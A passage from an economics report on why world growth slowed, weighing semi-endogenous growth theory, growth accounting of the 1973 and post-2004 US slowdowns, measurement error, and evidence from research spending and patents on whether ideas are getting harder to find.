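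Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use this limit to explain why no economy has sustained very fast growth. They put the ceiling on output growth at about 1.5 times the maximum rate of population growth. Their equations seem to imply a ceiling nearer 2.4 times, because output and capital must grow at the same rate in the long run. The 1.5 figure is about right for growth in output per head. With either figure, a population that could grow by at most 3% a year could not sustain economic growth of 10%.

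*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) argues that population growth had to leave its hyperbolic path once its characteristic time became comparable with a human life. Over human history, that time shortened from about 2,800 years to 64. But a lifetime is not a strict limit, because a population that grows by 2.9% a year, as America's did in the 1820s, doubles in 24 years.

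With a biological limit alone, population would keep growing at its maximum rate and economic growth would level off at its peak. Growth can also fall if people choose to have smaller families. The world's population growth peaked at little more than 2% and then declined, which fits that choice better than a biological limit. America's 2.9% included some immigration, but it still suggests that the world as a whole was below the biological maximum.

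The limit may have mattered earlier. In Kremer's model, technology first grows faster than population, so incomes rise, and people then choose smaller families because they are richer.

### How quickly growth should slow

Growth responds slowly when population growth falls, because researchers still draw on the stock of ideas from earlier generations and the research workforce is still growing, though less quickly. When idea growth is close to its long-run rate, the remaining gap shrinks by about λn a year. If λ is 1, half the gap closes in about 69 years when population grows by 1% a year, and in about 35 years when it grows by 2%. These figures are original calculations, but *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) also gives 69 years for 1% growth.

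Jones warns that this approximation is misleading when growth starts far above its long-run rate, because it then falls much faster at first. The exact time for half the adjustment is

ln(1 + g*/g₀) ÷ (λn)

where g₀ is the starting growth rate and g* the long-run rate. If the American research share stopped rising, for example, growth would start far above what population growth alone could support. Jones finds that half the adjustment would then take between 3 and 21 years if λ is 1. In another of his examples, with β at 3, growth moves halfway from 2% to 1% in 14 years. The adjustment is so quick partly because a long-run rate of 1% with β at 3 requires the number of researchers to grow by 3% a year.

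A fall in fertility differs because growth starts much closer to its new long-run rate. If growth in the number of researchers drops at once from 2% to 1% a year, with λ and σ equal to 1 and β equal to 3, half the adjustment takes 41 years by the exact formula. The table below is also an original calculation.

| Years after the drop | Growth of output per head (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
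| 25 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| Long run | 0.33 |

In practice the number of researchers has grown faster than the population, which speeds up the adjustment but makes the change proportionally smaller. Jones estimates that the number of researchers in America, Japan, Britain, France and West Germany grew by 4.8% a year between 1950 and 1993. If slower population growth had cut that to 3.8%, long-run growth in output per head would have dropped from 1.6% to 1.3%, and half the drop would have come within about 15 years.

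Lower fertility can't affect research until the children who were not born would have started work. If that delay is 25 years, the fall in population growth after the late 1960s would begin to affect research in about 1993. In the first example, half of its effect would not arrive until the 2030s.

The slowdown of 1973 was much too fast and too large to fit this pattern. Growth in American output per hour dropped by about 1.7 percentage points, while growth in the table falls by only 0.06 of a point in the first decade. Kremer suggested that ideas becoming harder to find, together with slightly slower population growth, might help to explain the productivity slowdown, but by these figures they could explain only a small part of it.

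Kremer's model suggests that output per head should have grown faster for a while after population growth peaked. When population growth begins to fall, idea growth is still catching up with earlier increases in population, so it can keep rising for a time. Slower population growth also reduces the pressure on land.

Rising education could extend the delay. Huang uses it to explain why population growth in the industrial countries peaked at the start of the twentieth century, while growth in income per head peaked only in the second half. American schooling rose by almost a year per decade during the century. If each extra year makes a researcher 5% more productive, as in an example of Jones's, this was equivalent to adding nearly 0.5% more researchers each year. By this rough calculation, rising education would offset about half of the effect of a one-point fall in population growth.

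Years of schooling cannot rise forever, and Jones notes that they have levelled off among young Americans since the 1990s. Rising education could thus have delayed the effect of smaller families by decades, but growth would then have started to decline well after 1973, and the decline would still have been gradual.

### The American record

US history is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. With the values used above, the fourfold fall in US population growth since the 1820s should have cut long-run growth in output per head from about 1.0% to 0.2% a year. But Roodman found that growth held steady at about 1.7%.

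Jones replies that ideas cross borders. Nobody expects Singapore or Luxembourg to grow only through the discoveries of its own researchers, and America too uses ideas from elsewhere. The relevant population is therefore that of all the countries advanced enough to contribute new ideas. This also explains why income per head tends to grow more slowly in countries with faster population growth. These countries can all use the same ideas, but one with many new workers must use more of its investment just to equip them.

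This reply revives the difficulty that Alexander partly recognised: if new ideas come from a few advanced countries, the 1960s peak in world population growth is a poor guide to the supply of researchers. Jones remarks that India's size made little difference to its growth, and it must also have made little difference to India's contribution to the frontier in the 1960s. World population became a better guide only once countries such as China and India began doing a substantial part of the world's research.

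The other reply is that a larger share of people now do research. In the United States, the share of workers who were scientists or engineers in research rose from about 0.25% in 1950 to more than 0.75% in 1993. In the five leading economies together, it more than quadrupled. Each increase in the share raises growth for a time, and Jones shows that a steady series of increases can hold growth at a constant rate above what population growth alone would support. The share cannot rise forever, because it cannot exceed 100%, but at under 1% it can still rise a lot.

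There is less evidence for this reply in the period before 1950. Engineers and chemists have made up a growing share of the American workforce since 1900, though that is only a rough guide to the amount of research. For the nineteenth century, Jones cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that much of American growth came from rising investment in buildings and machines. Education and research replaced that source of growth when it ran out.

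These replies reconcile the theory with the American record, but they also make it less informative. Several temporary sources of growth had to follow one another smoothly enough to keep growth close to 1.7% for two centuries while population growth fell by three quarters. Jones shows that such steady growth is possible, but the theory does not explain why it happened. The replies also limit what falling fertility can explain. If a rising research share can offset slower population growth for a century, a slowdown within that century needs another cause, or a reason why the research share stopped rising fast enough.

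### Theories in which growth does not need more people

In a rival family of theories, growth can continue without a growing population. The first versions, from the early 1990s, assumed that β was 0 for the whole economy, so a constant number of researchers could sustain constant growth. They also implied that more researchers would mean permanently faster growth. After 1950 the number of researchers rose severalfold but growth did not speed up, which made these versions hard to defend.

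Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt were among the economists who repaired the theory in the late 1990s. As Jones describes their models, β is still 0, but for each product or firm and not for the economy as a whole. A larger population supports more products, and research effort spreads more thinly across them. If N is the number of products, the second equation becomes:

growth rate of A = (R/N)^λ

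When the number of products rises in proportion to the population, research per product (R/N) depends only on the share of people who do research, not on population growth. If the population doubles, research doubles too, but it is spread over twice as many products, so each product improves no faster. Economists call these theories fully endogenous because decisions about how much to spend on research determine the long-run growth rate.

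If they are right, falling fertility slowed GWP growth only because it meant fewer extra workers and consumers. Output per head should have kept growing at the same rate, unless people also devoted a smaller share of resources to research. In the decade-by-decade figures given earlier, slower growth of output per head accounted for about three fifths of the slowdown, and demography could explain none of that.

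In these theories, growth stays steady only if the number of products grows at the same rate as the number of researchers. If the number of products grows slightly more slowly, economic growth accelerates without limit, and if it grows slightly faster, economic growth fades to zero. Peretto tried to explain why the two rates would match in *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020). In that model, more productive research attracts new firms, which spread research effort more thinly, and the profit motive brings in just enough of them to keep growth steady.

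Davidson points out two strange consequences of this. The number of firms should grow faster than the population, although many markets have become more concentrated, and output would reach infinity at a finite date if a government banned new firms. These are serious objections to this particular model, though some other market pressure might still maintain the balance.

Semi-endogenous theory depends less on exact parameter values, because any β above 0 gives steady growth if population growth is steady. Jones argues that a constant rate is natural for populations, since people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. But the human population has not grown at a constant rate, and United Nations demographers expect the rate to keep falling. The theory can therefore explain a period of steady growth, but it is a weaker reason to expect that growth to last. Davidson thinks the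 theory is about 75% likely to be the right explanation of recent steady growth.

The prospects are worse if the population shrinks. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones finds that living standards then stop rising in standard idea-based growth models, even if β is 0 for the whole economy. If λ is 1 and the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage each year, the rate of discovery falls by the same percentage, and all future discoveries add up to a limited gain.

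Economists have tried to choose between the two families by testing which measure of research moves with productivity over the long run. In semi-endogenous theory, sustained productivity growth requires a growing amount of research, while in fully endogenous theory, spending a constant share of GDP on research is enough. In 2007, Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt ran such tests on American data and favoured the fully endogenous family. They argued that growth in the amount of research had slowed since the 1950s without a matching decline in productivity growth.

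However, Erdil and Besiroglu cite later tests by Peter Kruse-Andersen (2017) and Dierk Herzer (2022) as evidence that semi-endogenous models fit the data on output, productivity and research better. Jones adds that β appears to be above 0 even for individual technologies and firms, where the repaired theories assume it is 0.

That product-level evidence is probably more informative than the tests on national data. Those tests cover only a few decades, and a semi-endogenous economy can take that long to adjust, so a delayed response to slower research growth can look like no response. The results also depend on how research is measured. The share of workers doing research in the leading economies rose fourfold after 1950 without speeding up growth, which counts against the fully endogenous theories, but research spending as a share of GDP is a more favorable measure for them.

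Fully endogenous and semi-endogenous growth theories would be easiest to tell apart if the research share stopped rising while the population still grew slowly. Growth would then continue at its existing rate under the fully endogenous theory, but would fall towards a third of the population growth rate under the semi-endogenous theory with β = 3.

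## Growth accounting: which inputs account for the slowdown

Economists use growth accounting to work out what changed when growth slowed. Firms may have added less capital, workers' skills may have improved more slowly, or firms may have got less extra output from the same inputs. The method uses the formula for total factor productivity (TFP) given earlier, usually rearranged to explain output per hour. Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2022), in *Why is productivity slowing down?*, applied it to five rich countries. For the United States in 1998–2005, their figures are:

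TFP growth = growth of output per hour − contribution of capital per hour − contribution of skills

1.37% = 2.62% − 1.09% − 0.16%

Each input's contribution is its growth times its share of income. "Skills" means the mix of workers by education, age and sex, with better-paid groups weighted more heavily.

TFP growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contribution of inputs, so it does not identify a cause. When Robert Solow introduced the method in 1957, he found that the growth of inputs explained only a minor part of American growth. Moses Abramovitz had already called the remainder "a measure of our ignorance". It reflects technology and data errors, but also how intensively firms use their machines and whether workers and capital are in the firms that use them best. Jones cites Italy and Spain, where TFP fell for two decades. Neither country can have lost its stock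 of ideas, so the likely reason is a worse allocation of workers and capital.

The contribution of capital does not identify a cause either, because firms buy fewer machines when growth is slow. If TFP growth falls by 1 percentage point and capital receives one third of income, output per hour will eventually grow 1.5 points more slowly. The standard calculation attributes 1 point to TFP and half a point to capital, although the fall in TFP growth caused all of it. Fernald and colleagues therefore compare capital with output instead of with hours worked. Capital then counts as a separate influence only if it grows more slowly than output, as it might when banks stop lending.

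### The break of 1973

Norsworthy, Kunze and Harper (1979), in *The Slowdown in Productivity Growth*, calculated that output per hour in American private business had grown by 1% a year since 1973, about a third of its rate in 1948–65.

In 1979 the economist Edward Denison made the best-known attempt to explain the slowdown. He first measured the contributions of capital, hours, education, the age and sex of workers, and other factors. These measurements already accounted for the arrival of the large and inexperienced baby-boom generation in the workforce, but they left most of the slowdown unexplained. He then went through 17 suggested explanations for the rest, including weaker research, fewer opportunities for major inventions, regulation and paperwork, high taxes, inflation, higher energy prices, the shift to services, bad management, a declining will to work, and errors in the data.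 No single explanation seemed able to account for so sharp a change, and Denison called the slowdown a mystery.

The unexplained part was large. In Denison's later figures, reported in Reed College's *Case of the Day*, TFP growth fell from 1.66% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 0.08% between 1973 and 1982. Denison's list included four of the rival explanations for the world slowdown (ideas, services, energy and regulation). His result makes it unlikely that any one of them explains the whole American slowdown, but it does not rule out any of them as a partial cause.

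*Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown* finds that the slowdown still appears in the data after three decades of revisions. It also finds that the slowdown was concentrated in energy-intensive industries, which points towards the oil shocks as a cause.

However, part of the slowdown may have come before the first oil shock. Kendrick's *Survey of the Factors Contributing to the Decline in U.S. Productivity Growth* puts TFP growth at 2.8% a year in 1948–66, 1.6% in 1966–73 and 0.8% in 1973–78. By these figures, more than half of the fall happened before 1973. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series quoted earlier shows a much sharper break in 1973. The choice of periods matters, because the Bureau's first period begins in 1960 and averages the fast early 1960s with the slower years that followed.

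Kendrick also finds that growth in American output per hour gradually accelerated, from about 0.5% a year in the early nineteenth century to 3.5% in 1948–66. On that measure, growth at the frontier was still accelerating in the 1960s, although growth in output per head had been steady since about 1900. The two measures can differ because people came to work fewer hours. But the Federal Reserve figures given earlier look more like an exceptional post-war boom than the last stage of a long acceleration.

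### The slowdown of the mid-2000s

American growth in output per hour slowed again after about 2004. Goldin and colleagues estimate that it fell by 1.61 percentage points, from 2.62% a year in 1998–2005 to 1.00% in 2006–17. TFP accounts for 0.91 points of the fall, capital for 0.71, and skills for none. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) attributes a similar share of the slowdown, 60–65%, to TFP.

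Fernald and colleagues (2025) instead find that TFP more than explains the slowdown in the United States and the large European economies. In their figures, capital and skills together contributed at least as much to growth after 2007 as before. Much of this disagreement comes from the method. If capital's share of income is one third, converting Goldin's American figures to the method that compares capital with output raises TFP's share of the slowdown from 57% to about 85%. The remaining difference probably reflects different periods and data. Investment therefore slowed mostly because TFP growth slowed, at least in America.

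The global financial crisis came too late to have started the American slowdown, which began around 2004 or 2005. The recession started at the end of 2007 and became severe only in September 2008. Fernald and colleagues add that past financial crises have not consistently harmed productivity in the long run. They think it more likely that computers and the internet raised growth for about a decade before the boost ran out. Europe's slowdown is harder to interpret because its dates fit both explanations. A slowdown that started in America would have reached Europe after a delay, at about the time of the crisis.

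Goldin and colleagues tried to estimate how much each candidate contributed in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Their estimates below are in percentage points of annual growth in output per hour.

| Candidate | France | Germany | Japan | Britain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth of capital per hour | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Slower improvement in skills | −0.09 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
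| Growing measurement error | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Fewer spillovers from intangible capital | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Slower growth of trade | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Smaller gains from better allocation | 0.42 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Sum of the estimates | 0.54 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 1.93 | 1.70 |
| Actual slowdown | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.75 | 1.61 |

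Intangible capital includes software, designs and research. Its spillovers are the benefits to firms that did not pay for it. Trade matters because companies had raised productivity by spreading production across countries, and this slowed. The allocation row measures how much productivity rose because business moved towards more efficient firms.

The contributions in the American column add up to almost exactly the size of the slowdown, but this is probably luck. The same method explains only about half of the French slowdown, and for Japan it gives a total two and a half times the size of the slowdown. For the other four countries, the measurement row repeats the American estimate, and the allocation row assumes the same share of the TFP slowdown as in America. Some candidates overlap, so their effects should not really be added together. Goldin and colleagues give a range of 15% to 195%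 for the share of the American slowdown that their candidates explain. The conclusion that no single cause explains the whole slowdown is much better supported than any individual number.

The table has no row for technology or population. Goldin and colleagues could not estimate technology's contribution. They argue that a slow trend such as ageing is unlikely to explain a sudden change on its own, unless the trend itself changed shortly before. The same objection applies to falling fertility. It could have begun to affect research by the mid-2000s, but in the earlier example, halving the growth in the number of researchers lowered growth by only 0.06 of a percentage point in the first ten years, a fifteenth of the fall in American TFP growth.

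### Whether the slowdown is a measurement error

Statistics may miss some of the benefits of smartphones, search engines and free online services. But missing the same amount every year would make measured growth too low in both periods, so these omissions can explain the slowdown only if they grew a lot. Goldin and colleagues estimate that output per American would have been $12,610 higher in 2017 without the slowdown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the total output lost since 2005 at $10.9 trillion, or $95,000 per worker.

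Of the growing errors that Goldin and colleagues found, the largest is in the price of digital access, which includes internet connections, mobile phones and streaming. When official statistics overstate the rise in a price, they understate the growth of output. They overstated the rise in the price of digital access by about 12.9 percentage points a year around 2000 and 19.4 points around 2010, while spending on it rose from 1.0% to 1.6% of GDP. Multiplying the overstatement by the share of GDP gives missed growth of 0.13 of a point a year around 2000 and 0.30 around 2010.

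Medical care adds about 0.03 percentage points to the error. Computers, communications equipment and software bought by businesses reduce it by 0.07 points, mainly because spending on the hardware shrank as a share of GDP. With some smaller items, the total is 0.21 points, or 13% of the American slowdown. Goldin and colleagues consider anything from zero to 25% plausible.

In 2016, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that official statistics already understated improvements in computer hardware before the slowdown, when America made more of it. Correcting the error therefore raised measured growth more in the earlier period and made the slowdown slightly larger. They also argued that free services such as web search mostly improve people's leisure time, which GDP was never meant to measure.

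In 2017, Chad Syverson used international data to test whether unmeasured digital output explained the slowdown. If it did, the slowdown should have been larger in countries that produced or used more digital technology, but he found no such relationship across dozens of countries. Existing estimates of the internet's value to consumers were also far smaller than the missing output.

Manufacturing data are further evidence that most of the slowdown is real, although measurement error exaggerates it a little. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) notes that economists usually regard manufacturing as the best-measured part of the economy, yet it slowed more than the rest. TFP growth in American manufacturing fell from 1.6% a year in 1990–2003 to 0.4% in 2003–21, while in private business as a whole it fell from 1.1% to 0.6%. Goldin and colleagues review studies of the earlier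 slowdown, which also attributed less than a third of it to measurement.

### American productivity since 2019

Fernald and colleagues saw little evidence that the pandemic had changed the slow trend. Output per hour jumped in 2020, but by mid-2022 it was roughly back on that trend. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), American output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, which began at the end of 2007. In the third quarter it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, though by only 0.3% in manufacturing (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

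Quarterly rates like this are a poor guide to the trend, as The Productivity Institute warned when productivity growth reached 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. Revisions can also change the average over several years. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked, which raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That revision was a third as large as the improvement on the previous cycle.

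Still, nearly seven years of 2.1% annual growth in American output per hour is hard to dismiss. That rate matches the average since 1890 and is well above the 1.4% of 2004–16, but far below the 3% or more of the post-war boom and the years around 2000. Growth therefore seems to have returned to its long-run average after an unusually weak period, without accelerating beyond it. This does not by itself show that TFP has recovered, because heavy investment can also raise output per hour.

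### The sources of American growth since 1950

Jones extended standard growth accounting by using semi-endogenous theory to break down TFP growth itself. Output per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, which he divides up as follows.

| Source | Contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0.0 |
| Rising education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
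| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The first three rows come from fairly direct evidence. Capital grew about as fast as output. Average schooling rose by almost a year per decade, and each extra year raises a worker's output by roughly 5–7%. The share of people with jobs rose from about 55% to 62%, mainly because more women took paid work. Together these account for 0.7 of a point, leaving 1.3 points for TFP.

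Jones attributes 0.3 percentage points of TFP growth to reduced discrimination against women and Black Americans, but considers this estimate very uncertain. The share of American doctors, lawyers and managers who were white men fell from 94% in 1960 to 60% in 2010. Another study found that resource allocation within manufacturing had worsened, though at least two thirds of that change may be measurement error.

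The last 1.0 point comes from new ideas. As in the earlier example, Jones assumes that population growth of 1% a year contributes 0.33 of a point, and attributes the other 0.67 to a rising research share. That 0.67 is the largest contribution in the table, and it is itself a remainder. If population growth were assumed to contribute 0.5 of a point, the rising research share would also contribute only 0.5.

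Population growth thus supplied a small part of American growth, although it is the only source in the theory that can last forever. Jones puts its share at about 20% in the original paper and about 15% in the 2023 summary. An earlier version of the calculation, in Fernald and Jones's *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), gives 21% for growth in output per hour from 1950 to 2007. That version uses a measured growth rate for the number of researchers but has no separate row for the allocation of talent.

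These temporary sources can hide the effect of slower population growth for decades. If growth in the labour force fell from 1% to 0.5% a year, growth in output per head would eventually fall by about 0.17 percentage points. Education alone added three times as much to growth. Rising employment also hid part of the 1973 slowdown. Hours worked per person grew faster than before, so although growth in output per hour halved, growth in output per head fell only from 2.50% a year in 1950–73 to 1.82% in 1973–95, according to Fernald and Jones.

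Even if the labour force had stopped growing, growth in output per head would eventually have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points, or 0.5 under the higher assumption. Both slowdowns in output per hour were at least three times that size, so slower population growth could not have caused most of either by reducing the supply of ideas. Jones's accounting averages over the whole period, so it does not show which source weakened at each break.

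As the temporary sources run out, growth in output per head should fade from 2% a year towards the 0.3% that population growth supplies. Education is likely to be the first source to run out. Americans born in the 1880s had about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later generations have had no more. Once these generations make up the whole workforce, education will stop adding half a percentage point a year to growth.

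The other sources could last much longer. Jones notes that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people. If development in China, India and other countries multiplied the number of researchers by three to seven, it could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Removing the barriers that keep women out of invention could add up to another 0.3 points in the United States, where only 12% of inventors were women in 2020. Gains of this size would replace much of the growth that education will soon stop contributing, so the fall towards 0.3% could take generations.

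## Measurements of research: whether ideas are harder to find

Growth accounting measures how fast productivity grew, but not how much research that growth required. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured that research for the American economy as a whole and for computer chips, crops, medicines and individual firms. The paper and its 2020 published version became the standard evidence that ideas have become harder to find.

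### How to measure research productivity

The measure is a ratio:

research productivity = percentage growth in productivity ÷ number of researchers

Companies and governments usually report how much they spend on research, not how many people do it. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide that spending by the average income of a male graduate. A laboratory that spends $10 million when graduates earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, whether the money goes on staff or equipment. If they divided by consumer prices instead, research would seem to be getting less productive even when it was not. Pay rises with productivity, so a team of constant size costs more each year even after inflation.

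Research productivity stays the same if β is 0 and falls as ideas accumulate if β is above 0. An "idea" here means an improvement of a given percentage. Breeders who add two bushels an acre to the corn harvest every year become less productive by this measure, because two bushels is a smaller percentage of a larger harvest. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. That is a fair objection to the title, but the benchmark suits the question of the world slowdown because the slowdown is a fall in percentage growth.

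### The evidence case by case

In the United States, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while TFP growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or by half every 13 years. At that rate, the country has to double its research every 13 years to keep growth constant. The measure of research includes spending on software, books, music and films, but leaves out research done abroad. Most of the 41-fold fall comes from the increase in research and only a small part from slower growth, so research productivity fell regardless of what caused the slowdown.

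Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, and found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The multiple ranges from 8 to 26 depending on how much of the research at firms such as IBM and Samsung counts as chip research. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

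Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year without speeding up. The table below counts only research on breeding and genetic modification.

| Case | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Fall in research productivity (% a year) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
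| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6 | 6.1 | 6.8 |

The crop figures are sensitive to what counts as research. When Bloom and colleagues add work on pesticides and weedkillers, the increase in effort on corn shrinks from 23-fold to about fivefold, and research productivity in cotton rises by 1.3% a year.

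For medicines, Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs approved by the American regulator. The number of approvals showed little trend while research effort rose ninefold, so by 2007 each researcher was producing one eleventh as many new drugs as in 1970. Approvals then recovered, and by 2014 each researcher was producing one fifth as many as in 1970. A count of drugs doesn't measure how useful each one is, so they also estimated the years of life saved by better cancer survival. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer. By 2006 the figure was just over one. It had risen from 1975 to the mid-1980s, so discovery in a field can become easier before it becomes harder.

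The evidence from individual firms is weaker. Bloom and colleagues used growth in sales, employment or market value as a proxy for new ideas, and found that research productivity at listed companies fell by about 9% a year on average. But they followed the same companies for two to four decades, and companies tend to grow more slowly as they get older and larger, so some of the fall would probably have happened even if ideas had been as easy to find as before.

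### Why β is about 3 for the economy and 0.2 for chips

β compares the fall in research productivity with the progress made over the same period:

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth in productivity

For chips, this ratio is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, it is about 5 ÷ 1.5, or a little over 3, which Jones rounds to 3. If some research is duplicated, so that λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the economy's β falls from 3.4 to about 2.7, by this report's own calculation.

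Research productivity thus fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, although chips have by far the smaller β, because chips improved so much more. Each doubling of chip density raises the research effort needed to keep growth at the same rate by 15% (β = 0.2), while each doubling of TFP raises it eightfold (β = 3). But chip density doubled more than 21 times in 43 years, and TFP growing at 1.5% a year takes 46 years to double once. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies put so much research into chips because nearly every industry could use better ones.

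The size of β determines how much growth an expanding research workforce can sustain. If the number of researchers grows by 6.8% a year, long-run growth is 34% with β at 0.2 and 2.3% with β at 3. β also determines how quickly growth slows once research stops expanding fast enough to sustain it. In the earlier example, growth moves halfway from 2% to 1% in 14 years. Jones finds that the same change would take 203 years if β were 0.2.

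Part of the gap comes from the units, however, because doubling the number of transistors does not make a chip twice as useful. If every 10% increase in density makes a chip about 1% more useful, usefulness grows by 3.5% a year, and the same research figures give a β of about 2. The estimate of 0.2 is therefore a poor guide to how quickly ideas get harder to find in industries whose output economists measure by value.

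### Patents per dollar of research

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth, such as an oil shock or weaker competition, also lowers their measure of research productivity. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used American patents to measure ideas separately from growth. They matched the patents to Census Bureau records of almost all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021, then examined how much research firms need to obtain a patent and how much firms grow when they patent more.

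Fort and colleagues found that, across all firms, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their late-1970s level by 2012–16. Among companies listed on the stock market, the group that Bloom and colleagues used, the ratio ended lower than it began. The results differ partly because manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s. Fort and colleagues adjusted research spending for consumer prices, not pay. Graduates' pay has tended to rise faster than prices, so patents per researcher across all firms probably rose by more than half.

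The increase in patents associated with a 10% increase in a firm's research also grew, from about 2.5% in the late 1970s to almost 5% by 2012–16. These figures come from comparing each firm with itself at different times, but they do not prove that the extra research caused the extra patents.

Fort and colleagues' results were less favourable in one test, which examined whether the average firm obtained fewer patents over time after allowing for changes in its research. They ran 18 versions using different measures of patents and research, and found a clear long-term decline in only two. But one of those two was the most direct version, which compared ordinary patents with research spending.

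The link between patents and growth did not weaken. In 1977–82, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster saw its sales per worker grow 1.2 points more over the five years. In 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. The growth that patents do not predict fell. Holding patents and employment constant, Fort and colleagues find that other factors added 8 percentage points to patenting firms' sales growth in 2002–07, but subtracted 3 points in 2007–12 and 1 point in 2012–17.

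They suspect that ideas now spread less easily between firms, perhaps because dominant companies keep rivals from using them. Companies have also moved production abroad, where American sales records miss it. An article in the magazine Asterisk puts more of the blame on markets, citing research that found less productive American firms had gained market share from more productive ones. Goldin and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the American slowdown after 2005 to smaller gains from better allocation of resources, so if they are right, this can be only part of the answer. If markets are the obstacle, extra researchers, including AI systems, would raise growth by less than Bloom and colleagues' results imply. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises this concern.

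The statistical method also cannot rule out depletion, because it compares firms that patent more with firms that patent less in the same period. If every new idea became less useful to the economy, firms with more patents could still outgrow the rest, and the general loss would appear among the "other factors". A patent can also raise its owner's sales by taking customers from a competitor, which adds little or nothing to total output. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang 2025) offers some support for this possibility. In American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the returns that firms earned on research rose sharply, but so did technological rivalry, and research seems to have become obsolete faster.

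### Whether patents measure ideas

American firms spent about 2.9 times as much on research in 2012–16 as in the late 1970s, after inflation. If patents per research dollar rose 1.5-fold, the number of patents more than quadrupled. Growth in sales per worker did not rise, so by this report's own rough calculation, each patent would now accompany less than a quarter as much growth as before. Either the typical patent contains less of an idea or firms make less use of patented ideas.

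Fort and colleagues tried to rule out falling patent quality in two ways. They counted how often other firms' patents cited each patent, and they counted breakthroughs, meaning patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both counts per dollar of research ended higher than they began, though breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom and then fell sharply before starting to recover.

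Neither count measures economic value directly. Many inventions are never patented because firms keep them secret. American courts allowed more kinds of software to be patented in the 1980s and 1990s, so some of the increase in patents may reflect changes in law. Some patents serve mainly to protect an existing business. The Census Bureau's *Older and Large Firms Produce More Patents* (2026) reports that older firms produce more patents than young ones, but that their patents have less impact. The NBER's *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* describes a study by Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag in which inventors hired by large, old firms earned 12.6% more than those hired by young firms, but obtained over 6% fewer patents. The share of inventors at large, old firms has risen since 2000. Research could therefore become less productive for the economy because of where inventors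 work, even if ideas are not getting harder to find.

A rising number of patents per researcher, even taken at face value, does not show that β is 0. If each patent adds one idea to a growing stock, β is 0 only if patents per researcher grow as fast as the stock, because only then can a fixed number of researchers keep the stock's percentage growth constant. Suppose the stock grew by 3% a year and patents per researcher by 1.2%, enough to raise them by half in 35 years. β would then be 0.6. Ideas would still be getting harder to find in the sense that matters for long-run growth, but much more slowly than a β of 3 implies.

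### Gordon's great inventions

The economist Robert Gordon argues from history instead of research budgets. *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) describes the century from 1870 to 1970 as exceptional because so many fundamental inventions changed daily life at once: electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, running water and sewers, modern medicine, and the telephone. Many of these changes could happen only once, as when piped water ended the work of carrying water into the house and waste out of it. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and passengers have hardly travelled faster since. Gordon argues that computers and the internet changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and the handling of information.

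This argument explains why growth was so fast in the middle of the twentieth century, which a constant β does not. The post-war boom fits a group of inventions that took half a century to spread and then finished spreading. The argument also gives a date for the slowdown.

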